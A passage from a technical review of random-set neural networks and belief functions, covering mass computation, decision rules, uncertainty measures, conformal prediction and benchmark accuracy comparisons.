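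Credal width may therefore detect unfamiliar images better with the full power set. The AUROC values do not show whether it does, because they appear to be computed from the entropy of the pignistic probabilities. The claim that a short list improves uncertainty estimates holds for entropy but has not been tested for credal width, which Manchingal and colleagues associate with ignorance.

They describe the results with UMAP as comparable to those with t-SNE, but do not say whether the two methods selected the same sets. Accuracy differed by 0.56 points, about six times the standard deviation they report for repeated runs. If the sets were the same, accuracy varies more between training runs than they report, and part of the gap between the short list and the full power set could be due to chance. If the sets were different, the choice of sets may have affected accuracy.

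Another experiment varied K on CIFAR-10 with a different backbone, ViT-Base-16. The largest possible K was 1,013, which includes every set except the empty set and the single classes. Accuracy was highest when K was close to the number of classes and lower at K = 0, where the network has ten separate sigmoid outputs. The larger sets did not improve on the usual alternative, an ordinary softmax network, which reached 87.21% on this backbone compared with 86.75% for the random-set network.

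Woodley and colleagues found less benefit from larger sets for detecting held-out classes. They compared budgets on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, and Roman Empire, a network of the words in a Wikipedia article. Using only single classes gave the highest average AUROC, while adding larger sets gave more consistent results and the best individual run. Their paper contradicts itself on whether the budget for Roman Empire was the full power set, so the comparison provides little evidence about how to select a short list.

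The 2025 language-model paper reports the cosine similarity between Llama 2's answers and the reference answers on CoQA, a set of questions about short texts. Closer matches score higher. The ordinary model scored 0.69.

| Number of added sets | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.67 |
| 4,000 | 0.68 |
| 8,000 | 0.71 |
| 16,000 | 0.66 |
| All four lists combined | 0.69 |

Only the list of 8,000 sets beat the ordinary model. With K fixed at 8,000, changing the penalty weights also varied the score between 0.66 and 0.71, with no clear pattern, so differences of this size may be largely noise. The experimenters used CoQA's validation questions as their test set. If they chose K from these scores, the reported advantage over the ordinary model is probably overstated.

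None of the papers on random-set networks for images, graphs or language includes a control with the same number of sets chosen at random, so the experiments cannot show that grouping similar classes is better than adding any other sets. Each extra output trains the network on another yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows either a cat or a truck, and training on related questions can improve a network's features even if the sets make little sense.

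A suitable test on CIFAR-10 would be to train networks with the 20 most overlapping sets, 20 random sets of the same sizes, and the 20 least overlapping sets, repeating the training for each choice and drawing the random sets several times. If all three choices gave the same accuracy, the extra outputs would explain any gain over K = 0. Images that people find ambiguous between two particular classes would be a more demanding test, because a network can assign mass to that pair only if the pair is among its chosen sets.

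## Computing masses from a limited list of sets

A random-set network outputs belief values, but its probability intervals and pignistic probabilities depend on masses. On the full power set, Möbius inversion recovers the masses with an alternating sum of belief values. The same formula can give badly wrong masses when the list of sets is limited, because some of its terms are missing.

Suppose the budget contains the single classes a, b and c, with beliefs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the triple {a, b, c}, with belief 1, but no pairs. To find the triple's mass, the formula subtracts the beliefs of sets that lack one of its members and adds those of sets that lack two. With no pairs to subtract, the result is

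1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2

which is impossible for a mass. If no pair has any mass of its own, the beliefs in the pairs are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and subtracting them would have brought the result down to 0. The correct method for a short list is to work from small sets to large ones, subtracting masses instead of beliefs:

m(A) = Bel(A) − Σ m(B) over all listed B strictly inside A

This gives 1 − (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0 for the triple.

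### Inverting the inclusion matrix

The recursion amounts to inverting a matrix. Let Z have one row and one column for each listed set, with a 1 where the column's set is contained in the row's set and a 0 elsewhere. Then Bel = Z m, so m = Z⁻¹ Bel. When the sets are ordered from smallest to largest, Z has ones on the diagonal and zeros above it, so the inverse always exists. In the example, the triple's row of Z is (1, 1, 1, 1), and its row of Z⁻¹ is (−1, −1, −1, 1).

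Kennes and Smets (2013), in *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform*, a paper written around 1990 and posted online later, give the general rule for the entries of the inverse. The entry μ(A, A) is 1, and for B strictly inside A,

μ(B, A) = −Σ μ(B, C) over all listed C with B ⊆ C and C strictly inside A

This rule produces the usual alternating signs on the full power set, but the signs can differ on a shorter list. The printed formula does not account for this.

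The recursion assumes that unlisted sets have no mass. If they do have mass, valid beliefs can produce invalid masses. For example, with four classes, the true mass might be 0.6 on {a} and 0.4 on {a, b}, while the list includes {a}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} but not {a, b}. Both triples have belief 1, so each gets a mass of 0.4 after subtracting the 0.6 on {a}. The three masses add up to 1.4, which leaves −0.4 for Θ. Adding {a, b} to the list fixes the problem. In general, valid beliefs give valid masses if the list contains every non-empty intersection of its members.

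### Which formula the networks use

Manchingal and colleagues give the alternating sum and apply it to their limited list of sets. This should be harmless with their published selection method, because a triple normally enters the list only if all its pairs do, and the alternating sum then agrees with the recursion. But their example predictions for digits suggest that the actual lists may include triples without all their pairs.

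One of their printed predictions indicates that the code either used the recursion or had more of the pairs in its budget. For an unclear photograph of a cat, the belief is 0.413 in {deer, airplane, bird} and 0.366 in {deer, bird}. If {deer, bird} were the only listed pair inside that triple, the alternating sum would give the triple more mass than {deer}, which has the largest mass of the five sets printed. The triple is not among those five sets, however.

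Woodley and colleagues also give the alternating sum. It is correct for their default list, the full power set, but their driving experiments used pairs and triples chosen by confusion counts. That method doesn't guarantee that every pair within a listed triple is also listed.

*Random-Set Large Language Models* states that Möbius inversion cannot be used on a limited list of sets and gives the recursion instead, although the printed equation has m(A) where the sum needs m(B). The choice of formula matters for this model because its list contains single tokens and groups that do not overlap, so a group of three has no listed pairs inside it. For every group with an odd number of members, the alternating sum would add the single-token beliefs instead of subtracting them. Developers can test an implementation on the four-set example above, where a mass of 2 means the formula is wrong.

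### Repairing invalid masses

Correct inversion still gives invalid masses if the beliefs are inconsistent with one another. *Exact bounds of the Möbius inverse of monotone set functions* (2015) shows how far masses can fall outside the range 0 to 1, even when beliefs lie within it and never decrease as a set grows. The range of possible masses widens almost as fast as 2^n for n classes. With ten classes, a belief of 0 in every set of up to five classes and 1 in every larger set gives Θ a mass of 126. Small errors in the beliefs also add up. If all 1,023 beliefs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in m(Θ) would have a standard deviation of 1.6.

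After training, Manchingal and colleagues set negative masses to zero and give Θ the remainder, but this repair can fail. Suppose the beliefs are 0.6 in a, 0.5 in b, 0.9 in {a, b} and 0 in a third class. The pair's mass is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.2. Setting it to zero raises the total from 0.9 to 1.1, so Θ would need a mass of −0.1. Dividing everything by 1.1 gives valid masses of 0.545 for a and 0.455 for b, but removes all sign of ignorance, even though the network's belief in {a, b} was only 0.9.

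The cat photograph suggests that the published code includes some such extra step. The belief in {deer, cat} is 0.479, the mass of {deer} is 0.310, and the mass of {cat} is at most 0.052 because it is not among the five largest. The pair's mass should therefore be more than 0.11, enough for third place, but the pair is missing from the list. Rescaling a total above 1 would shrink the masses and could explain the discrepancy.

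Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, describe a repair that includes rescaling. They adapted two language models to answer medical exam questions with four options, using one output for each of the 14 non-empty sets smaller than Θ. With q(A) for the mass of A after negative values become zero, the repair is

s = Σ q(A), r = max(0, 1 − s)

m(A) = q(A) / (s + r), m(Θ) = r / (s + r)

Their recursion also differs slightly from the one above because it subtracts only the positive masses of smaller sets. This prevents an invalid negative mass on a pair from inflating the mass of a triple that contains the pair.

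Every prediction contained negative values and needed the repair. The total exceeded 1 on 95.84% to 99.92% of the 1,273 test questions, depending on the model and how it was trained. On those questions, r is zero, so no mass goes to Θ, the set that leaves all four options possible. On average, the repair changed the masses by a total of 1.23 to 2.81, more than all the mass in a valid prediction.

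These rates may not hold for image networks. The loss used by Achara and colleagues has no penalties for invalid masses, and its main term depends only on the repaired masses. Once the total exceeds 1, doubling every q(A) leaves those masses unchanged, so the main term does nothing to lower the total.

Rescaling also lets unrelated sets affect an answer's interval. In an example from Achara and colleagues, {B, C} and {A} each have a value of 0.6 before rescaling, which gives answer C a credal width of 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. If the value for {A} rises to 0.9, the width for C falls to 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, even though the value for {B, C} is still 0.6 before rescaling.

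### Masses that are valid by construction

Applying softmax to the masses makes repair unnecessary, but in Manchingal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test it gave 92.47% accuracy, while the penalties gave 93.53%.

Part of the loss may come from how the softmax is applied. Manchingal and colleagues describe applying it to the masses computed from the beliefs. With 30 sets, a perfect prediction has mass 1 on the true class and 0 on the other 29 sets, and softmax turns the 1 into e/(e + 29), or about 0.09. But they also mention "mass logits", which suggests that the softmax takes unbounded raw scores, and these would avoid this limit. The result is therefore weak evidence against valid-by-construction designs in general.

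A simpler design outputs one raw score per set, applies softmax to get the masses, and adds them up to get beliefs, so it needs no inversion. Achara and colleagues used such a softmax over all 15 non-empty answer sets in a controlled test with invented medical conditions, but they did not compare its accuracy with the sigmoid design's.

Softmax never gives a set exactly zero mass, so when the list is long, it can spread small amounts of mass over thousands of irrelevant sets. Manchingal and colleagues suggest using sparse mass functions instead. One candidate is *evidential softmax*, which assigns zero to every output whose raw score is below the average and applies softmax to the rest. With scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 1, and the outputs are 0.88, 0.12, 0 and 0. Training needs a small adjustment because the log loss is infinite if the correct output is set to zero. The method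 was designed for ordinary probabilities, and no one has yet shown whether it helps random-set networks choose useful sets.

### The cost of inversion and combination

For the full power set, Kennes and Smets found the *fast Möbius transform*, which is much faster than evaluating each sum separately. It handles one class at a time. For class a, it goes through every set that contains a and subtracts the current value of the same set without a from that set's value. It then does the same for b, and so on. After the last class, the beliefs have become masses. The table shows the number of additions or subtractions.

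| Classes | Separate sums | Fast transform |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 75 |
| 10 | 57,002 | 5,110 |
| 15 | 14,283,372 | 245,745 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 10 million |

Kennes and Smets proved that no algorithm in a broad family needs fewer steps. The number of steps still roughly doubles with each extra class, because the power set doubles in size.

If the list of sets is fixed, a program can compute Z⁻¹ once before training and then obtain all the masses with one matrix product. The full matrix has 900 entries for 30 sets and 16 million for the 4,000 sets used with ImageNet. Most entries are zero, so a sparse format avoids nearly all the work. For the language model's 40,000 sets, the full matrix would have 1.6 billion entries, but each token belongs to only one group, so about 32,000 subtractions are enough.

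Combining masses by Dempster's rule is harder, because the direct method on the full power set multiplies every pair of masses. With n classes this takes 4^n multiplications, or about a million for ten classes. Kennes and Smets reduce this to 2^n by first converting each mass function to *commonalities*, where the commonality of A is the total mass of all sets that contain A. Before rescaling, the combined commonality of each set is the product of its separate commonalities.

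Combining even short lists can quickly increase the number of focal sets. A list of p sets combined with a list of q sets produces up to p × q different intersections. *Reasoning with random sets* gives an example in which three belief functions with five focal sets in total are combined with a prior, and the result has 17. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially. Suppose there are 20 classes and 20 sources, and each source puts half its mass on Θ and half on the set of all classes except one, with each source excluding a different class. The combination puts mass on all 2^20 subsets.

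IRISA, a French computer science laboratory, offers one toolbox that stores the whole power set and another that stores only the focal sets. But Dempster's rule is hard to compute in general, whatever the storage format. Pekka Orponen proved in 1990 that it is #P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. No known algorithm does this in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

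Combination still takes little computation in two special cases. If every source assigns mass only to single classes and Θ, so does the combined result. If a classifier needs only the relative plausibilities of single classes, it can multiply each class's plausibilities across the sources, because the commonality of a single class equals its plausibility.

### Shrinking an existing mass function

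Long before random-set networks, researchers developed several ways to shorten a mass function, partly to control this growth. Manchingal and colleagues compare their repair to these methods, but the older methods start from valid masses, and some guarantee how the bounds will change.

Suppose the masses are 0.5 on {a}, 0.3 on {a, b}, 0.15 on {b, c} and 0.05 on {c}, and only three focal sets are allowed. The table shows the resulting belief–plausibility intervals.

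| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [0.5, 0.8] | [0, 0.45] | [0.05, 0.2] |
| Keep the three heaviest sets and rescale | [0.53, 0.84] | [0, 0.47] | [0, 0.16] |
| Merge {b, c} and {c} into their union | [0.5, 0.8] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.2] |
| Merge {b, c} and {c} into their intersection | [0.5, 0.8] | [0, 0.3] | [0.2, 0.2] |
| Move masses to nested sets | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.2] |

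The simplest method keeps only the sets with the most mass, but it preserves neither bound. In this example, it raises the lower bound for a and lowers the upper bound for c. Merging sets into their union never raises beliefs or lowers plausibilities, so the new intervals always contain the old ones. Merging them into a non-empty intersection does the opposite, so the result expresses more knowledge than the original. Unions are therefore the more cautious choice. However, the new intervals may not contain the old ones if Dempster's rule is applied after merging, because merging changes the conflict mass and hence the rescaling.

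Nested approximations use a chain of sets, such as {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and move each mass to the smallest set in the chain that contains its original set. The intervals again contain the original ones. *Belief functions on lattices* (2008) gives a formula for the masses of a nested function. When the classes are sorted by plausibility, each mass is the difference between two successive plausibilities. A nested function over a thousand classes therefore needs only a thousand numbers.

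The formula requires the highest plausibility to be 1. Rescaling the plausibilities to meet this condition can break the bounds. If one class has probability 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each, the rescaled plausibilities are 1 and 0.2, and belief in the first class rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

A more basic drawback of nested sets for classifiers is that at most one class can have a belief above zero, because a chain contains at most one single-class set. If a photograph is known to show a cat or a dog with equal probability, the cautious nested approximation puts 0.5 on one animal and 0.5 on the pair. The intervals become [0.5, 1] for that animal and [0, 0.5] for the other, even though both probabilities were known to be exactly 0.5.

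## Turning masses into decisions and uncertainty scores

In the cat, dog and truck example, the random-set network assigned masses of 0.4 to {cat}, 0.2 to {dog}, 0.1 to {truck}, 0.2 to {cat, dog} and 0.1 to Θ. These masses give belief–plausibility intervals of [0.4, 0.7] for cat, [0.2, 0.5] for dog and [0.1, 0.2] for truck. A program that labels photographs has to turn these intervals into an answer, and a program that passes doubtful photographs to a person needs a single number to sort them by. There are several methods for each task, and they can give different results.

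### Choosing one class

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. The expected utility of answering "cat" is then the probability of cat, which the masses only bound. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews the main ways to proceed. A cautious rule values each focal set at the worst outcome it allows, and an optimistic rule values it at the best:

cautious value = Σ m(A) × (lowest utility in A)

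optimistic value = Σ m(A) × (highest utility in A)

For the answer "cat", the cautious rule excludes the mass on {cat, dog}, while the optimistic rule includes all of it. The cautious value is therefore the belief in cat, and the optimistic value is its plausibility. The pignistic rule averages the utility within each set, which gives the pignistic probability.

| Rule | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
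| Cautious (belief) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pignistic | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Optimistic (plausibility) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

All three rules choose cat. Their choices differ if the masses are 0.45 on {truck}, 0.15 on {cat} and 0.4 on {cat, dog}. The cautious and pignistic rules then choose truck, which scores 0.45 under both, but the optimistic rule chooses cat, which has a plausibility of 0.55. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the cautious and optimistic values, with weight α (the pessimism index) on the cautious value and 1 − α on the optimistic one. In this example, it chooses cat if α is below 0.25.

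*Interval dominance* can return more than one class. It removes a class if its plausibility is lower than another class's belief. Truck's plausibility of 0.2 is lower than cat's belief of 0.4, so truck is removed. Dog's plausibility of 0.5 is higher than cat's belief, so dog stays and the answer is {cat, dog}. Denœux used this rule to leave the class of some of the heart patients undecided.

Interval dominance can keep too many options, because it compares the worst case for one option with the best case for another, even if no single probability vector produces both. A stricter rule, *maximality*, compares the two options under the same vector. The two rules agree when each option names a single class and the utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because the lowest possible value of P(cat) − P(dog) is Bel(cat) − Pl(dog). They differ when payoffs are more varied. In Denœux's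 example with four investments and three economic scenarios, interval dominance eliminates none and maximality eliminates two.

### Which probability vector to bet with

Smets defended the pignistic rule in two steps. First, anyone whose betting rates do not add up like probabilities is open to a *Dutch book*, a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. This supports betting with some probability vector, but not with any particular one. For the second step he required linearity. If T turns a mass function into a probability vector, then

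T(αm1 + (1 − α)m2) = αT(m1) + (1 − α)T(m2)

Linearity means, roughly, that if a coin toss will decide which of two mass functions applies, the betting probabilities before the toss should be the average of the two possible sets of betting probabilities after it. Each set's mass can then be divided separately. If classes outside the set get none of its mass and classes inside it are treated alike, the mass must be divided equally among the classes inside.

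Smets later derived linearity from the principle of maximising expected utility. Denœux finds this derivation complex and thinks it needs critical re-examination. He also notes that few people had found linearity compelling as an axiom. Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed a different axiom, under which the value of a set depends only on its best and worst outcomes. For a bet on cat, {cat, dog} and {cat, dog, truck} both include a win and a loss, so Jaffray's axiom gives them the same value, while the pignistic rule gives them 1/2 and 1/3. Accepting Jaffray's axiom therefore means replacing the pignistic rule with some mixture of the cautious and optimistic values.

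Like Laplace's principle of indifference, the pignistic rule depends on how finely the class list divides the possibilities. Suppose the developers split "dog" into six breeds, and the network has no evidence about the breed. The pignistic probability of cat then falls from 0.533 to 0.441, and the dog breeds overtake it with a total of 0.446. The intervals for cat and for dog as a whole do not change.

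The main alternative is the *normalised plausibility*, which divides each class's plausibility by the sum over all classes. In the example it gives 0.5 for cat, 0.357 for dog and 0.143 for truck. It has the advantage of agreeing with Dempster's rule. Suppose two independent sources each put 0.5 on {cat} and 0.5 on {cat, dog}. The normalised plausibility of cat is 2/3 for each source. Multiplying the two vectors and rescaling gives 0.8 for cat, and so does combining the masses first and then computing the normalised plausibility. With pignistic probabilities, multiplying and rescaling gives 0.9, while combining the masses first gives 0.875.

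Normalised plausibility is not linear, however, and unlike the pignistic probability, it can fall outside the belief–plausibility bounds. With masses of 0.45 on {truck}, 0.15 on {cat} and 0.4 on {cat, dog}, the interval for truck is [0.45, 0.45], but its normalised plausibility is 0.32. Splitting "dog" into six breeds also raises the breeds' total normalised plausibility from 0.36 to 0.77. Denœux knew of no argument for using this vector to make decisions rather than as an approximation. Choosing the most plausible class is the optimistic rule and involves no rescaling, so it needs no such argument.

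Each ordering of the classes produces a corner of the credal set, and the pignistic vector is the average of these corners over all orderings. Manchingal and colleagues describe it as the credal set's centre of mass, but the two can differ because the centre of mass averages over every point in the set, not only its corners. In the example, the six orderings give (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) twice, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) twice, and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) once each. Their average is (0.533, 0.333, 0.133), while the centre of mass of the four-sided region with these corners is slightly different, at (0.527, 0.327, 0.147).

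### Vague answers and rejection

A user may prefer the answer "cat or dog" to a guess between them. To account for this, the designer assigns a utility to answers that are correct but imprecise. For example, a correct single class might be worth 1, a pair that contains the right class 0.7, the full list of classes 0.5, and a wrong answer 0.

| Answer | Cautious | Pignistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
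| Cat | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| {cat, dog} | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Θ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cautious and pignistic rules give {cat, dog}, and the optimistic rule gives cat. The pair scores higher than cat if its utility is above 0.5 under the cautious rule, 0.615 under the pignistic rule and 0.778 under the optimistic rule.

The choice of utilities strongly affects whether a classifier prefers sets to single classes. If a correct set of n classes were worth only 1/n, no set could beat the most probable single class under the pignistic rule, because the set's expected utility would be the average probability of its members. Preferring "cat or dog" to either class alone therefore requires valuing a correct two-class answer at more than half as much as a correct single class. That is reasonable for a doctor who can order another test, but less so for a machine that has to put each item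 in one bin.

Shafer proposed replacing utilities with weighted goals. Denœux applies the idea to classification with three goals: a correct answer with one class, with at most two classes, and with any number of classes. If the weights are 1, 1 and 2, a correct single class meets all three goals, for a total of 4. A correct pair meets the last two, for a total of 3, and the full set Θ meets only the last, for a total of 2. The score of an answer A is the sum Bel(A) + Pl(A) multiplied by the answer's total. In the cat example, the scores are 4.4 for cat, 5.1 for {cat, dog} and 4 for Θ. This method is equivalent to using utilities of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 with a pessimism index of one half, so the designer still has to choose weights that serve as utilities.

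*Rejection* means giving no answer, for example by passing the photograph to a person. It has the same utility whatever the true class is, and the classifier rejects unless some answer is worth more. If rejection has a utility of 0.6 and only single-class answers are allowed, the cautious and pignistic rules reject the example photograph, but the optimistic rule still selects cat.

Masses can also change whether a classifier rejects an input, in a way that a single probability vector cannot. Suppose rejection is worth 0.3 and there are two photographs, each of a cat or a dog. For the first, the two animals are known to be equally likely. For the second, there is no information about which is more likely. Under the pignistic rule, either animal is worth 0.5 for both photographs, so the classifier rejects neither. Under the cautious rule, either animal is worth 0.5 for the first photograph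 but 0 for the second, so the classifier rejects only the second.

### Four scores for uncertainty

Manchingal and colleagues use two scores for random-set networks. The first is the *pignistic entropy*,

H = −Σ BetP(c) ln BetP(c) over all classes c

and the second is the credal width. A third score, *non-specificity*, comes from Didier Dubois and Henri Prade:

NS = Σ m(A) ln |A| over all focal sets A

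Non-specificity is zero when all the mass is on single classes and ln K when all the mass is on a set of K classes. The fourth score is the ignorance mass, m(Θ).

| Masses | Entropy | Width | Non-specificity | m(Θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat, dog and truck example | 0.970 | 0.3 | 0.248 | 0.1 |
| 0.533 cat, 0.333 dog, 0.133 truck | 0.970 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 cat, 0.5 dog | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
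| 1 on {cat, dog} | 0.693 | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 cat, 0.4 on {dog, truck} | 0.950 | 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| 1 on Θ | 1.099 | 1 | 1.099 | 1 |

Pignistic entropy mixes ignorance with randomness. The first two rows have the same entropy because they have the same pignistic probabilities, but their widths are 0.3 and 0. The third and fourth rows also have the same entropy, although one represents known even odds between two animals and the other represents complete ignorance between them. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses pignistic entropy to represent aleatoric uncertainty. That label doesn't fit the last row, where total ignorance has the highest entropy of all.

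The other three scores are zero for any ordinary probability vector. Width concerns only the predicted class, so it does not reflect the ignorance between dog and truck in the fifth row. It also gives "cat or dog" and "anything" the same score. The ignorance mass does not reflect partial ignorance at all. Non-specificity gives sensible values for all six rows, although its scale grows with the number of classes. The choice hardly matters in a network with K + 1 masses, because the width equals m(Θ) and non-specificity equals m(Θ) ln K, so all three scores rank inputs in the same order.

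In thesis experiments on CIFAR-10 with six kinds of model, Manchingal found that entropy was strongly linked to confidence, but non-specificity was hardly correlated with it. Entropy and confidence are almost bound to be linked because both are calculated from the same probability vector. The weak correlation shows that non-specificity contains different information from confidence, but it doesn't show that this information is about ignorance.

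### Does the size of a credal set measure ignorance?

Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023) showed in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* that volume is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty with two classes but less meaningful with three or more. Volume seems a natural measure because a larger credal set contains more candidate probability vectors.

With two classes, the credal set is a line segment, and its volume is its length, which equals the credal width. With three classes, the credal set lies inside a triangle, and its volume is an area. If all the mass is on {cat, dog}, the credal set is one edge of the triangle and has zero area, even though the mass gives no information about which of the two is correct. High dimensions are also a problem, because with ten classes the space of probability vectors has nine dimensions, and halving a credal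 set in every direction divides its volume by 512.

Later work on credal classifiers has kept the sets but measured them in other ways. Manchingal and colleagues cite the 2023 paper to show that several measures exist, then choose width, which does not drop to zero when the set is flat. In their evaluation framework, they use non-specificity and justify it with axioms. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) calls credal sets a more natural representation of epistemic uncertainty than any single distribution. That supports using the sets, but the objection is to summarizing them by their volume.

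No measure of size can separate ignorance from the fitting errors that also put mass on larger sets.

### A guarantee from conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a method for turning any classifier's scores into sets of classes that contain the right one with a chosen probability. It needs a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled examples that played no part in training. Manchingal and colleagues apply it to random-set networks with the score

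s(x, c) = 1 − Pl(c)

which equals the belief that the class is something other than c. A high score means that the class fits the input badly.

With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 95%, the procedure computes the score of each example's true class and uses the 951st smallest score as the threshold. For a new photograph, the predicted set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold. In the example, the scores are 0.3 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.8 for truck, so a threshold of 0.6 would give {cat, dog}.

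If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true class's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 951/1,001 chance, just over 95%, of being among the lowest 951, which gives the guarantee. Formally, the guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information.

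Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images. Their printed formula omits the new example from one count, which could lower coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The 95% coverage is an average over photographs and possible calibration sets. It doesn't apply to each class separately, so a classifier could cover 99% of trucks and 85% of cats. For one set of 1,000 calibration examples, the true coverage typically differs from the target by about 0.7 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't hold for unfamiliar inputs, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration data. If the true class is missing from the list of classes, no predicted set can contain it.

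The coverage guarantee also does not depend on the quality of the belief function. Using a softmax probability, or even a random number, as the score would give the same coverage. A better score gives smaller sets, so the useful way to compare methods is by their average set size at equal coverage.

Nothing in the definition of belief or in the training loss guarantees that between 40% and 70% of the photographs to which a network assigns the interval [0.4, 0.7] for "cat" actually show cats. A developer can count how many do in a test set and may find that the intervals are roughly right, but must repeat the count for each network and each source of data.

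### Scoring imprecise predictions

Accuracy ignores imprecision because it compares only the top class with the label. Manchingal and colleagues propose a score that takes both into account, with lower values being better:

E = d + λ × NS

Here d is the distance from the true label to the nearest corner of the credal set, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ is the price of imprecision. For a label that names one class, the divergence is −ln of the probability given to that class. The nearest corner gives it the highest probability the credal set allows, so the score reduces to

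E = −ln Pl(true class) + λ Σ m(A) ln |A|

If the photograph in the example shows a cat, d is 0.357 and E is 0.605 with λ = 1. An ordinary network with the same pignistic probabilities would score 0.629. Manchingal and colleagues chose the nearest corner because measuring from the centre would favour networks that output a single vector. Measuring from the farthest corner would replace plausibility with belief, making the score infinite whenever the true class has a belief of zero.

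Measuring distance from the nearest corner keeps the penalty for claiming ignorance low. Total ignorance has a distance of zero and a total penalty of λ ln K, while a uniform probability vector has a penalty of ln K. For any λ below 1, total ignorance therefore scores better than the uniform vector, even when the classes are known to be equally likely. With two classes and λ = 0.1, a forecaster who knows the true odds would get a better expected score by claiming total ignorance, unless one class had a probability above about 98.7%. Even at λ = 1, the report with the best expected score for a coin known to be fair puts a mass of 0.44 on {heads, tails}, where an honest report would put none. The score thus measures a trade-off between closeness and precision, but it does not reward honest reports.

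Comparing different kinds of model requires a credal set for each. For Bayesian networks, ensembles and evidential deep learning, the framework takes many predicted probability vectors and finds the lowest probability they give to each set of classes. It then converts these lower bounds to masses by Möbius inversion and sets negative masses to zero. Adding samples can widen the bounds but never narrow them, so the number of samples (100 for the Bayesian and evidential networks, 15 for the ensemble) affects how imprecise each model appears.

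The table shows the average scores on CIFAR-10.

| Model | d | NS | E, λ = 0.1 | E, λ = 0.5 | E, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.069 | 0.223 | 0.415 |
| Interval network (CreINN) | 0.058 | 0.596 | 0.117 | 0.356 | 0.654 |
| Bayesian network (LB-BNN) | 0.243 | 0.166 | 0.259 | 0.326 | 0.409 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.002 | 2.267 | 0.229 | 1.136 | 2.270 |
| Prototype network (E-CNN) | 0.193 | 1.609 | 0.354 | 0.998 | 1.802 |
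| Random-set network | 0.398 | 0.009 | 0.399 | 0.403 | 0.407 |

The random-set network ranks last at λ = 0.1, fourth at 0.5 and first at 1. It overtakes the Bayesian network only at about λ = 0.99, and its lead of 0.002 at λ = 1 is well within the sampling error of about 0.02 for its own average over 10,000 images.

Manchingal and colleagues advise choosing λ by the task. They suggest a low value for sorting crop photographs, where the system can pass unclear cases to an expert, and a high value for a self-driving car, which has to act. λ therefore expresses a preference, and a ranking means little unless λ is stated. But the case for a high λ in a car is doubtful, because overstating a model's certainty does not make the model safer.

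Models that output a single probability vector have no imprecision to penalize, so their scores do not depend on λ. Averaging the ensemble's predictions into one vector gave a score of 0.195, which is better than that of every model in the table at λ = 0.5 and above, including the same ensemble with its spread kept.

The ranking depends just as much on how the framework measures imprecision. Manchingal and colleagues also measured it as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set, and the random-set network then came last at all ten values of λ from 0.1 to 1. They prefer non-specificity because it separated correct from incorrect predictions more clearly.

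By the evaluation's own standard, a good model should be imprecise when it is wrong. On misclassified CIFAR-10 images, non-specificity averaged 1.566 for the ensemble and 0.076 for the random-set network. The random-set network's average distance on these images was 5.56, which corresponds to a typical plausibility of 0.004 for the true class. It therefore ranks first at λ = 1 because it is precise on almost all images, including those it misclassifies.

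## Measured results on images, text, graphs and language models

Most published tests of random-set networks measure how often the top class is right and whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. Manchingal and colleagues ran the largest set of these tests, on images, for their 2025 conference paper. Overlapping teams have since tested the design on graphs and in language models.

### Accuracy on images

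Manchingal and colleagues compared the random-set network with the five other methods from their timing tests: an ordinary softmax network, the Bayesian methods LB-BNN and FSVI, a deep ensemble and ENN. All six used ResNet50. On the four smaller image collections, every network started from random weights and trained for 200 passes through the data, with the same batch size, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation. On ImageNet, every network started from pre-trained weights to save time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

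| Data | Random-set | Softmax | Deep ensemble | ENN | LB-BNN | FSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.71 | 99.12 | 99.25 | 99.07 | 99.58 | 99.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.53 | 92.08 | 92.73 | 91.55 | 89.95 | 80.29 |
| Intel Image (scenes) | 94.22 | 90.89 | 91.98 | 91.49 | 90.49 | 88.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.61 | 65.50 | 70.53 | 68.02 | 59.89 | 53.34 |
| ImageNet | 79.92 | 78.56 | 78.77 | 71.82 | 72.48 | 62.56 |

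The random-set network had the highest accuracy on all five collections and made predictions as fast as the softmax network. It beat the ensemble by 0.80 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.15 on ImageNet. Over five training runs on each smaller collection, its accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.09 points, so random variation in training probably does not explain the CIFAR-10 lead. The ImageNet figures have no standard deviations.

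Manchingal and colleagues also trained softmax and random-set versions of several other backbones on CIFAR-10.

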